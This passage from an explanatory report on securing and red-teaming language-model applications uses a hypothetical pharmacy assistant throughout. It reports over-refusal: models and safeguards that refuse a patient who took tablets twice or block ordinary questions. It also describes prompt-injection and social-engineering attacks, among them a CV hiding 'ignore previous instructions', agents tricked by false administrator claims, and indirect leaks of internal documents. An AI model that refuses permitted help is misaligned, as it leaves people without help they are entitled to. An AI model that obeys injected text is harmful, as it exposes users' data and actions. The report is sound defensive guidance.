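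Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) had the highest severity rating, critical. Ma and colleagues report a lower share for other flaws in language-model software, but their paper gives the gap as 15.5 percent in one place and 28.8 percent in another. Selection affects this share too. In 20 of the 41 cases, a program ran code or a formula that the model had written, and letting an attacker run code is a severe flaw in any software. Bounties may also draw people towards the worst flaws. The sample is too small to establish how much more dangerous the model makes a flaw, but flaws of this kind can be as serious as any other.

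### Where the repairs went wrong

Ma and colleagues also had AI agents try to repair the flaws, testing all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four language models. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, withstood every variant of the attack and passed tests of its normal functions. The attacks used fixed malicious outputs in place of a model's replies, so the results did not depend on whether an attack happened to trick a live model.

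On average, the combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the flaws that needed the model, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other 75. Before any adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for the flaws that needed the model. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for programming language, severity and their other factors together, the ratio rose to 0.78, where 1 would mean no difference. The gap may not last, since one of the strongest combinations, the tool OpenHands with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, did almost equally well on both groups, repairing 22 of the 41 and 42 of the 75, and better models have appeared since.

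One failed repair involved LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects models to data. LlamaIndex let a model write database queries in SQL and ran whatever it wrote, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the server. The repair agent blocked queries containing certain dangerous words, including "attach", so it also blocked harmless queries that contained them. LlamaIndex's developers had instead set the database to refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded.

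In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a model's reply could contain web page code that ran in a user's browser. The repair agent made such code harmless in the part of the program that handles most messages, but some messages bypassed that part and were displayed unchanged. The developers put their protection at the last step before display, which every message has to go through.

Depending on the repair tool, 27 to 44 percent of failed repair attempts kept the program working but left it open to attack, and 11 to 25 percent stopped the attack but broke something users need. Correct repairs also took more work for flaws that needed the model. The developers changed a median of 43 lines to fix these flaws, compared with 14 for the others.

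Both of the developers' repairs use conventional methods. Both are designed for the possibility that the model writes something harmful, and they check its text at the point where it becomes an action. For example, if the pharmacy's assistant could search the stock database, the developers could give it a database account that can only read stock levels. A list of forbidden words would protect the database less well and would eventually block an innocent question.

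### Ordinary flaws in finished products

Microsoft's red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source tool, in a video-processing application. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how an attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to request data from internal systems. Such systems often trust these requests because they come from one of the company's own machines. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery, and it did not involve the language model. The product team installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access to limit what an attacker could gain from any future flaw in it.

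Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a weakness in GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot that let eavesdroppers reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of their tokens, the words and pieces of words in which a model produces text. Encryption hid the words but not these lengths. Here too, the remedy was to change how the application sends its replies rather than to change the model.

The attack on Lilli shows how much damage an ordinary flaw can do when it gives access to a model's instructions. Lilli is an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. Tens of thousands of its staff use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent to attack it. The agent got in through SQL injection, a kind of flaw that has been around for nearly 30 years.

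Suppose the pharmacy's leaflet search builds a database query by joining the developer's text ("find leaflets whose title contains") to whatever a visitor types. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types SQL instead of a drug name, which can change what the query does, for example so that it returns patients' records. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a blank where the visitor's text belongs. The application sends that text to the database separately, and the database treats it only as something to look for, even if it looks like a command.

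Lilli's developers had applied this fix only in part, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. A search reached Lilli as a set of values, each labelled with a field name. The developers had parameterised the values but joined the field names directly to the query. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameters protect values but not the names of tables and columns. Developers have to secure those names another way, such as by accepting only names from a fixed list. CodeWall also reports that Lilli had more than 200 addresses where other programs could send it requests, and that 22 of them required no login, including the one with this flaw.

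CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and change the whole database, which held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It says the agent also found 95 configurations containing Lilli's system prompts and model settings. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts because they were in the same database, though CodeWall does not claim to have done so. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, had missed the flaw for more than two years.

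McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed a vulnerability within hours. It said its investigation, conducted with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not confirm CodeWall's numbers or mention the prompts in its statement.

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven, since CodeWall published no screenshots or samples. He distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data the attacker opened, and data the attacker took. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey's statement is about access, so both accounts could be true. Kiledjian also doubts CodeWall's claim that a rewritten prompt leaves no trace in the logs, because that depends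 on how the company logs changes to its database. The only source for the account of the failed penetration tests is Price, who sells an alternative to them.

Even on the cautious reading, the Lilli case supports CISA's view of where break-ins start. A login check on every address and proper handling of field names would have stopped this one, but the possible damage is newer. If the pharmacy keeps its system prompt in a database the website can write to, an intruder could delete the line that sends questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. No code would change, so the developers' usual review of code changes would not catch it. Kiledjian recommends treating prompts as critical assets, with controls on who can change them, a version history and monitoring for changes. Companies have long done this for other important settings. A red team could check whether any account the website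 uses can edit the prompt.

### Agents that can run commands

Many companies give their agents much more power than the pharmacy's assistant has. Suppose the pharmacy's two web developers also use an agent that reads bug reports, edits the site's code and runs the tests. In July 2026, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described what the red team of the chipmaker NVIDIA had found in six months of testing agents, from coding tools to always-on digital assistants. The agents that the team managed to exploit typically had the same four failures.

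The most common problem was a lack of access control. Some agents held a particular employee's passwords or keys but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so any colleague could use that employee's access. NVIDIA's testers found it much harder to attack agents that ignored people without permission to use them.

The failure with the worst consequences was that an agent's tools let it run any command. Companies often try to contain this with a list of approved commands or a second language model that reviews each command. But software development involves running tests and installing packages, and both can run whatever code the test or package contains. A reviewer will probably approve what looks like a routine installation, even if an attacker wrote the package. NVIDIA advises companies to avoid tools that can run any command where possible, and otherwise to run them in a sandbox,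 an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

Many of the exploited agents could also connect freely to the internet, which let an attacker send data out or control the agent's machine directly. Where a company allowed outgoing connections only to a short list of destinations, the testers had to do everything through the chat. Their attacks were then slower and less reliable, partly because agents sometimes began to refuse their requests.

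The remaining failure undermines standard advice about storing secrets, such as the key that lets the pharmacy's site connect to its database. Security engineers have long recommended putting secrets in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program in memory, so that they aren't left in a file. This is reasonable as long as only the developer's own code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands there can print all the variables, and so can anyone who steers the agent. NVIDIA's testers obtained secrets even when network restrictions stopped them from sending data out, because the agent gave them the secrets in the chat.

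NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a dedicated store, from which only the process that needs a secret can fetch it. If an agent's task requires a credential, the agent should get a short-lived one that works only for that task and stops working when the task ends. At the pharmacy, storing secrets in environment variables remains reasonable for the patients' assistant, which cannot run commands, but not for the developers' agent.

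The most common attempted protection NVIDIA's team encountered was a line in the system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour. The testers often got round it by giving the agent a plausible reason for their request, such as that they were administrators fixing a fault. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports a similar result from a red team exercise on a customer support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, but it revealed records of its tool calls and its internal documents when asked indirectly. El Yadini concludes that only output filtering fixes the problem.

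NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own. Still, it found that access control and network restrictions, which security teams also use on ordinary servers, made the testers' work harder, while appeals to the model's judgement did not.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent cure

The NCSC's objection concerns what happens when an attacker does influence the model. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, set it out in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many experienced security professionals assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, and he considers the comparison dangerous because it leads them to expect that it can be fixed in a similar way.

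Suppose a recruiter's application uses a language model to score CVs against the requirements for a job. It sends the model the developer's instructions and the text of each CV in a single prompt. One candidate has hidden a sentence in her CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. If the model does so, the application has treated data as an instruction, as happens in SQL injection.

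A parameterised query protects against every value a visitor could type, including ones nobody has thought of, because a database engine handles instructions and data differently.

A language model has no such difference to use. It receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and uses all of them to predict which token is likely to come next. A developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and that instruction are just more tokens. They make the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence, as does training it to prioritize the developer's instructions, but neither method makes this impossible. Filters that look for known attacks can also miss new ones, because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways.

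David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should concentrate on limiting what a tricked model can do. They should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and work out the worst possible result. The safeguards should be ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

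One rule he cites, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. At the pharmacy, a supplement maker who slips a document into the leaflet library has no right to order refills, so the model should not be able to order any while it is reading leaflets. The drawback is that a patient who asks about ibuprofen and requests a refill in the same message could no longer get both from the model at once. The developers could instead have her confirm the refill with a button, which ordinary code would handle.

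Some products lose much more usefulness when their capabilities are restricted. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, explains the danger of an agent that can read private data, process text from outsiders and communicate with the outside world. An assistant that answers email needs all three abilities to be of much use. According to the article, the best-known examples of prompt injection in August 2026 were still mostly demonstrations by researchers, although Google had reported a 32 percent rise in malicious attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

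David C's point that a model only predicts tokens does not prove that it will always be easy to trick, since training could in principle make it follow hidden instructions very rarely. He allows for this by writing that prompt injection "may never" have a complete cure. The disagreement is then about how rare such failures must be, which depends on the harm they could do. If the model occasionally recommends a supplement because of a planted leaflet, a pharmacist may be able to correct the mistake. If it can hand over every patient's record, even one successful attack is too many, and an attacker can keep trying until one works.

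Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, memory errors that were a serious problem in the early 2000s and that engineers have since largely brought under control through layers of defence. Lilli, however, shows that even a complete fix fails when developers apply it to only part of the input. Still, the optimists and the pessimists give developers nearly the same advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that developers must assume a model will "produce arbitrary output" if it receives untrusted input, and will reveal any private information in that input.

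The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the NCSC and three other agencies. The guidance tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. It also warns of the confused deputy problem. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through the agent changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent was allowed to do these things. The guidance recommends granting as little access as possible and warns against checking permissions only when the system starts instead of each time the agent acts.

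The NCSC still supports conventional security. Software developers conventionally separate data from instructions, but this can't be done inside a language model, which makes other conventional measures more important. In August 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had acted without authorisation, the NCSC issued interim advice that organisations should always run agents in a robust sandbox and be able to stop them immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said at about the same time that established security fundamentals remain essential.

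### Which practices carry over

Penetration testing has to change more than most practices, because a tester can't rule out prompt injection by trying some attacks and seeing them fail. But she can test what would happen if an attack succeeded. One way is to replace the model's replies with fixed malicious ones, as Ma and colleagues' benchmark did. A tester at the pharmacy could send the application a request to refill a stranger's prescription, as if the model had written it, and check whether the code refuses. The test gives the same result each time and takes no special knowledge of language models.

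She would still need to test the conversation itself, which many security testers have little experience of doing. In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testing firms, introduced a separate standard for firms that test systems built on language models. According to Professional Security, CREST said its members' clients were asking for more information about testers' AI credentials.

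The table applies the evidence to six common practices.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | What it means for an AI application |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Yes, unchanged | Every address that accepts requests needs a login check, and an agent should answer only people with permission to use it. |
| Least privilege (granting only the access a task needs) | Yes, with changes | The code should check permission each time the model calls a tool, and the model should have fewer privileges while it reads text from outsiders. |
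| Patching | Yes for ordinary components, but not as a cure for prompt injection | Updating FFmpeg removed a known flaw. No update can guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions. |
| Input checks | Yes for values that ordinary code handles, but they fail as a barrier against prompt injection | The dose calculator can reject an impossible weight. No filter can recognise every malicious sentence, so the application must also check the model's output before acting on it or displaying it. |
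| Secrets | Only with changes | Environment variables stop being safe once an agent can run commands in the same environment. Secrets belong in a separate store, and an agent should get only narrow credentials that soon expire. |
| Penetration testing | Yes, with additions | Testers should attack the ordinary code as before, question the model, and check what the application does when the model's output is malicious. |

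## How to test a base model for gaps that matter to one application

Good security limits the damage when the pharmacy's model goes wrong, but it doesn't reveal which patients will get bad answers. Model providers do extensive testing that a pharmacy chain with two web developers can't match and has no reason to repeat. OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, with expertise ranging from nuclear risks to healthcare, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from large AI developers. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on a single kind of misuse. Providers run these tests on the model rather than on the pharmacy's product, so whether the pharmacy needs its own tests depends on how much the model's behaviour changes inside that product.

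### Whether a model's safety carries over

Bloomberg researchers An, Zhang and Dredze measured one such change in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025). They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with instructions to use only five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for the question. The second arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the pharmacy's assistant uses its leaflets in much the same way. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

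Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with the documents than without them. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, went from 0.3 percent unsafe answers to 9.2 percent, and from failing in 7 of the study's 16 risk categories to failing in all 16.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. The paragraphs contained no harmful answer in 94.7 percent of cases, and in those cases Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe reply 7.9 percent of the time. In a sample of these replies, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes put harmless material to a harmful use, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored its instructions and added dangerous details from its training. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a question asked on its own but doesn't prepare it for the same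 question when it comes with sources to summarise.

The provider's work still helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 0.7 percent of the time with safe documents, and the order of the models from safest to least safe changed little. A developer who picks a model that refuses well by itself will probably have a safer product. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which seemed safe with documents because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2 percent of harmless questions.

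In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) investigated why giving a model documents can make its answers less safe. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with unrelated documents. All of the documents came from Wikipedia. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the document contained the answer. Every model was safer with unrelated documents than with none, so a longer prompt alone does not cause the problem.

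The documents on the same topic are the closest match to those behind Bloomberg's surprising result, and the models responded to them differently. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5 more noticeably so. Safe documents therefore make some models less safe, but perhaps fewer than Bloomberg's study suggests. Qwen-2.5's results are the best reason to test a model again with documents. It was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with either kind of relevant document, so a developer who chose it only for its score without documents would not have known about the drop.

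Both studies used models that are now old or small, and newer ones may do better. The studies also provide little evidence about the pharmacy's main worry. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical advice because they consider the category poorly defined and too dependent on context.

### Rules that only one product has

A provider can't train its model to respect limits it doesn't know about. The pharmacy wants its assistant to talk only about medicines and the pharmacy's services. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to limits of this kind. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. They asked each assistant 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first as they stood and then after another model had disguised them as the assistant's normal business. They also asked questions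 that the assistant was supposed to answer. The table gives the results in English for the commercial models.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
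| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The two best models were good at this task, and the field has advanced since. But developers often choose cheaper models, and those failed in quite different ways that a developer couldn't have predicted from the maker's name. GPT-4o mini refused to help a third of the people it should have helped, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every undisguised off-topic question.

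Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may also break more serious rules. They didn't test that link. A model might well answer an off-topic maths question because it is harmless, yet still follow a strict rule about children's doses.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied higher-stakes rules and what happens when two of them apply at once. For example, a patient might ask a pharmacy's assistant what is in her new tablets and whether they are causing her rash. The assistant may answer the first question but not the second, because it must not give a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For every request, they decided in advance what a good reply had to include and avoid.

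They compared five models on these combined requests and on simpler ones that each involved one rule. The models got 2.4 to 4.2 percent of the simpler requests wrong, and 15.9 to 49.3 percent of the combined ones. The longest combined requests caused hardly more errors than the shortest, so length doesn't explain the gap. When a model got a combined request wrong, it usually got one half right, either giving the permitted information or withholding the rest, and failed on the other.

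Liu and colleagues also put 90 such requests to three city government chatbots in service, and judged 44 of the replies wrong. They chose requests likely to cause trouble and used a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what share of residents get a bad answer. Of 1,000 real cases they examined from working chatbots, 47.6 percent involved more than one rule, so a test plan that covers the pharmacy's rules one at a time would miss much of what patients ask.

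Content filters can have the same gap. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 10,400 questions from four red team events at Bloomberg, where people from security, engineering and finance attacked tools that answer financial questions. Annotators sorted the questions by a list of risks specific to finance, such as leaking confidential information or giving partial investment advice, and marked 5,898 as unsafe. The researchers then ran four openly available filters on them.

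With their standard settings, the filters caught between 7 and 22 percent of the unsafe questions, and between 1 and 12 percent of the unsafe answers. "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice on a share fund, got past nearly all of them. The test is partly unfair, since nobody built the filters to spot investment advice. But they also did poorly on offensive and embarrassing content, which they do cover. In that category, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines missed cases with false alarms, compared with 0.94 on its makers' own test.

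Adding descriptions of the missing risks to the filters' instructions did not solve the problem. With these longer instructions, ShieldGemma caught 35 percent of the unsafe questions but also blocked 32.8 percent of 649 ordinary business questions. Gehrmann and colleagues did not test the filters that commercial providers run, which may be better.

### Testing at both levels

Microsoft tested both the model and the product when it built Bing Chat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and gathered more than 20 of its own experts in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields. They explored the model freely before Microsoft added any protections, and listed the risks. While Microsoft developed Bing Chat, more than 50 experts tested the product with its protections in place, focusing each week on particular features and risks. They found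 risks that were not on the list and had to change their priorities.

Microsoft's account doesn't name the new risks, so readers can't judge how serious they were. But it does suggest a sensible way to divide the testing. A company can test the model before it has a product, which Microsoft says helps it decide what the model is suitable for. Tests of the product then cover everything the company has added since.

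Smaller organisations can do this too. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a 2025 pilot in which a Singaporean government body paired 17 organisations that had built applications on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing products for offensive or dangerous content, and 13 of them had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is more useful for learning how to test an application than for estimating how often applications fail.

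### Planning the pharmacy's tests

The pharmacy should first list who will use the assistant, what data it can access and what the worst outcomes would be. Its users include patients, parents, carers, people who write English with difficulty and, occasionally, thieves. The data include prescriptions, stored conversations and leaflets. The worst outcomes include a child's overdose, a stranger reading a patient's record and a person in crisis getting no help.

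Research on medicines suggests where to look for less obvious harms. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures by a system that reviewed British patients' medication. Only 14 percent were factual errors. The rest were failures to reason about the situation, such as applying a standard rule to a patient it did not suit. The pharmacy's assistant does a different job, but its developers would benefit from tests in which the right answer depends on who is asking. For example, ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for many people with a headache but a poor one for somebody with kidney disease.

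Testers also need to judge whether an answer is safe for the particular patient. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that replies to health and financial questions scored 5 out of 7 for safety when evaluators ignored the user's circumstances. When they considered them, the score for highly vulnerable users fell to 3. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies a similar method to real conversations, but considers only what the user had revealed by that point. That is a fair way to score the model, but the pharmacy should also require the assistant to ask for a child's weight if the parent hasn't mentioned it.

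Next, the developers should read the provider's documentation and note beside each harm whether the safety system is supposed to prevent it. They will probably find that the system covers self-harm and hate speech but not doses. Public checklists can help them spot omissions, but these lists are short. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Singapore's draft guidelines for testing applications cover hallucination (plausible but false output), undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack, but not over-refusal.

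### From the model to the finished site

The developers can now send their questions directly to the model, with the provider's safety system switched on. Microsoft says that testers usually do this through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developers should use the same model version and filter settings as the real site.

If the pharmacy uses a model that somebody has fine-tuned, or trained further, for the pharmacy's own purposes, it should test that model from the beginning as if it were new, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for models with this problem.

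The developers then ask the same questions with the system prompt added, and again with the leaflets added as well. Adding one thing at a time lets them see which change caused a new failure. They can use the conditions from *RAG-Safety-Bench* and try each question with a leaflet that contains the answer, one that covers the same medicine but not the answer, and an unrelated one. The second case will be common because a search program often finds the right leaflet but the wrong passage.

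Finally, they should test the finished site twice through the page that patients will see, first with the pharmacy's own safeguards off and then with them on, to learn what the safeguards contribute. They should run the tests without safeguards on a private copy of the site.

Conversations need testing at this stage as well as single questions, because one mistake early in a conversation may make later answers worse. Lei and colleagues tricked an assistant built to answer staff questions into answering one disguised off-topic question, then asked it other off-topic questions without disguise. When the assistant ran on Llama-3.3-70B, it refused 99.6 percent of the undisguised questions before the trick and only 53.0 percent afterwards.

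The pharmacy can also look inside its own application. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has a tool that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. The AI Verify Foundation describes how testers compared the tool's final recommendations with a doctor's and checked the facts that the model had taken from the reports. They then used ordinary code to run those facts through the official guideline's decision tree. If a recommendation was wrong, they could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. At the pharmacy, a tester could similarly check what weight the model passed to the dose calculator, because a wrong weight would give a child the wrong dose even if the calculation was correct.

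### Who tests, and in what order

Microsoft recommends that testers start without a list of harms, because a list directs their attention to known problems. The team then lists the harms they find, with definitions and examples, to guide later rounds. The team should keep adding to the list and prioritize harms that are severe or likely in that setting. Microsoft also suggests considering whether testers should swap subjects between rounds, since a new person may try something different.

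Some testers must know the field. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and engineers wrote 376 medical prompts. Reviewers with medical training found 20.1 percent of the replies from four versions of ChatGPT inappropriate. Many of the errors would have looked plausible to a web developer. Testers also need expertise to recognise when an alarming question is legitimate. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of asking whether a company has used child labour, which might worry an engineer but is routine for a financial analyst.

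But experts differ from typical patients. *MedRiskEval* (2025) criticises earlier medical red teaming, including Chang and colleagues' event, for taking only the expert's point of view. A trial at Oxford shows how much this can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some had help from one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

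When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than people who didn't use them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's opening message left out information the model needed. In other cases, the user didn't take up a good suggestion from the model. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

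The models in the trial are old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing information, but it would still depend on how people answer. A pharmacist who tests the assistant will mention the child's weight without thinking, and so won't see what happens when a parent forgets. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. These did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would fail. The pharmacy therefore needs to recruit some real parents and patients, who can work from made-up cases so that nobody's health depends on the answers.

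### Four diagnoses from one table

Suppose the pharmacy has done all this for four possible failures, testing for each one 20 times at every stage. The invented numbers below show how many of the 20 attempts produced the failure.

| Failure | Does the provider claim to prevent it? | Model with its safety system | With system prompt and leaflets | Finished site, own safeguards off | Finished site, own safeguards on |
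|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong paracetamol dose for a child | No | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reply misses a hint of self-harm | Yes | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Pregnant patient told that ibuprofen is fine | No | 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| No help for a patient who took her tablets twice by mistake | No | 3 | 8 | 8 | 14 |

The wrong paracetamol dose is a harm the safety system does not cover. The model makes the mistake by itself, the provider never promised to prevent it, and the system prompt and leaflets make no real difference. Twenty attempts are far too few to tell 5 failures from 6. With the pharmacy's dose calculator, the failure does not occur in these tests.

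The provider's safety system covers self-harm, but weakly. Its filter may work well when a patient states her intention outright and fail when she only hints at it. The pharmacy should report this to the provider, since every other customer has the same problem, but the pharmacy can't wait for the provider to act.

The application causes the bad advice about ibuprofen, since the model nearly always got this right until the developers added their own material. A likely cause is that the leaflet search returned the passage on headaches without the one on pregnancy, and the system prompt instructed the model to rely on the leaflets. Repeating the test with the system prompt but not the leaflets would help confirm this. No test of the model alone could have found the problem, and the pharmacy's safeguards barely reduce it.

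The model sometimes refused to help the patient who took her tablets twice, which is an example of over-refusal. The system prompt made these refusals more common, and the pharmacy's own safeguards made the problem worse. The safeguard responsible is presumably the one that reduced the missed hints of self-harm. It did so by ending any conversation that mentions too many tablets and showing the number of a crisis line.

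A method from psychology called signal detection theory can show whether this safeguard is any good. A higher refusal rate may mean that a system has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or merely that it refuses more of everything. Let *H* be the share of dangerous requests that the system stops, and *F* the share of harmless requests that it stops. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Two quantities then separate the possibilities:

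*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the system is better at telling the two kinds apart, and a lower *c* means that it is more likely to refuse. With its safeguards off, the pharmacy's site detected 14 of 20 hints of self-harm and wrongly stopped 8 of 20 harmless conversations. *H* is therefore 0.70 and *F* is 0.40, which gives a *d′* of 0.78 and a *c* of −0.14. With the safeguards on, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.70, so *d′* is 0.76 and *c* is −0.90. The safeguards made the site much more likely to end a conversation but did not improve its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

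System prompts often have the same effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 were more likely to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones, and clearer instructions did not reliably help. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, so the evidence on them is limited.

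When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8 percent of disguised off-topic questions, up from 37.3 percent. But it accepted only 56.6 percent of proper questions, down from 96.7 percent. A team that tested only for forbidden answers would have seen the improvement and missed the drop.

Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most people ask harmless questions. Gehrmann and colleagues imagine a filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, on a service where one request in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter catches every malicious request, it will block about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. Changi Airport's testers therefore reviewed the requests its chatbot had refused and counted how many it should have answered. The pharmacy could do the same every month.

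### What the interface hides

The pharmacy sends text to its provider and gets text back, and it often can't tell what happened in between. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores entirely because moderation on the providers' interfaces blocked the prompts before they reached the models. A patient is equally safe whether the moderation or the model stops a harmful request. But the developers don't learn how the model would respond to a harmful request that the moderation missed, and a change to the moderation could expose behaviour they have never tested.

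The pharmacy's testers may also not be allowed to ask everything they want to. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models because their questions would have broken the commercial models' terms. Anthropic's biosecurity experts used an interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to get. The pharmacy should ask its provider for permission before testing anything dangerous, because the provider may otherwise close the account that the live site depends on.

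The provider can also change the model behind the interface. Chang and colleagues found that for 81 prompts, 21.5 percent of the total, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer and at least one later version did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Even so, a newer model can be worse at something the pharmacy cares about. The developers should test again when the provider replaces the model or when they edit their system prompt.

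They also can't inspect the model's training data or weights to find out why it doubles a child's dose, so they have to ask about each of the other medicines to learn which ones it gets wrong. That is possible if the pharmacy sells only a few dozen medicines for children, but parents can phrase the question in far more ways than anyone could try.

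## What a found failure shows, and what a clean test shows

Nobody can try every way a parent might phrase a question, so the pharmacy's managers will have to judge the assistant from a sample. They would probably like the red team to certify that the assistant is safe. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, large AI developers used tests in much this way for a couple of years, justifying releases with benchmarks and red team exercises in which their models proved unable to do dangerous things.

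Microsoft warns readers of a red team's report not to treat specific examples as a measure of how common a harm is. Even alarming examples may show failures that almost never happen. If the testers found no failures, they may have asked the wrong questions.

### From one failure to a failure rate

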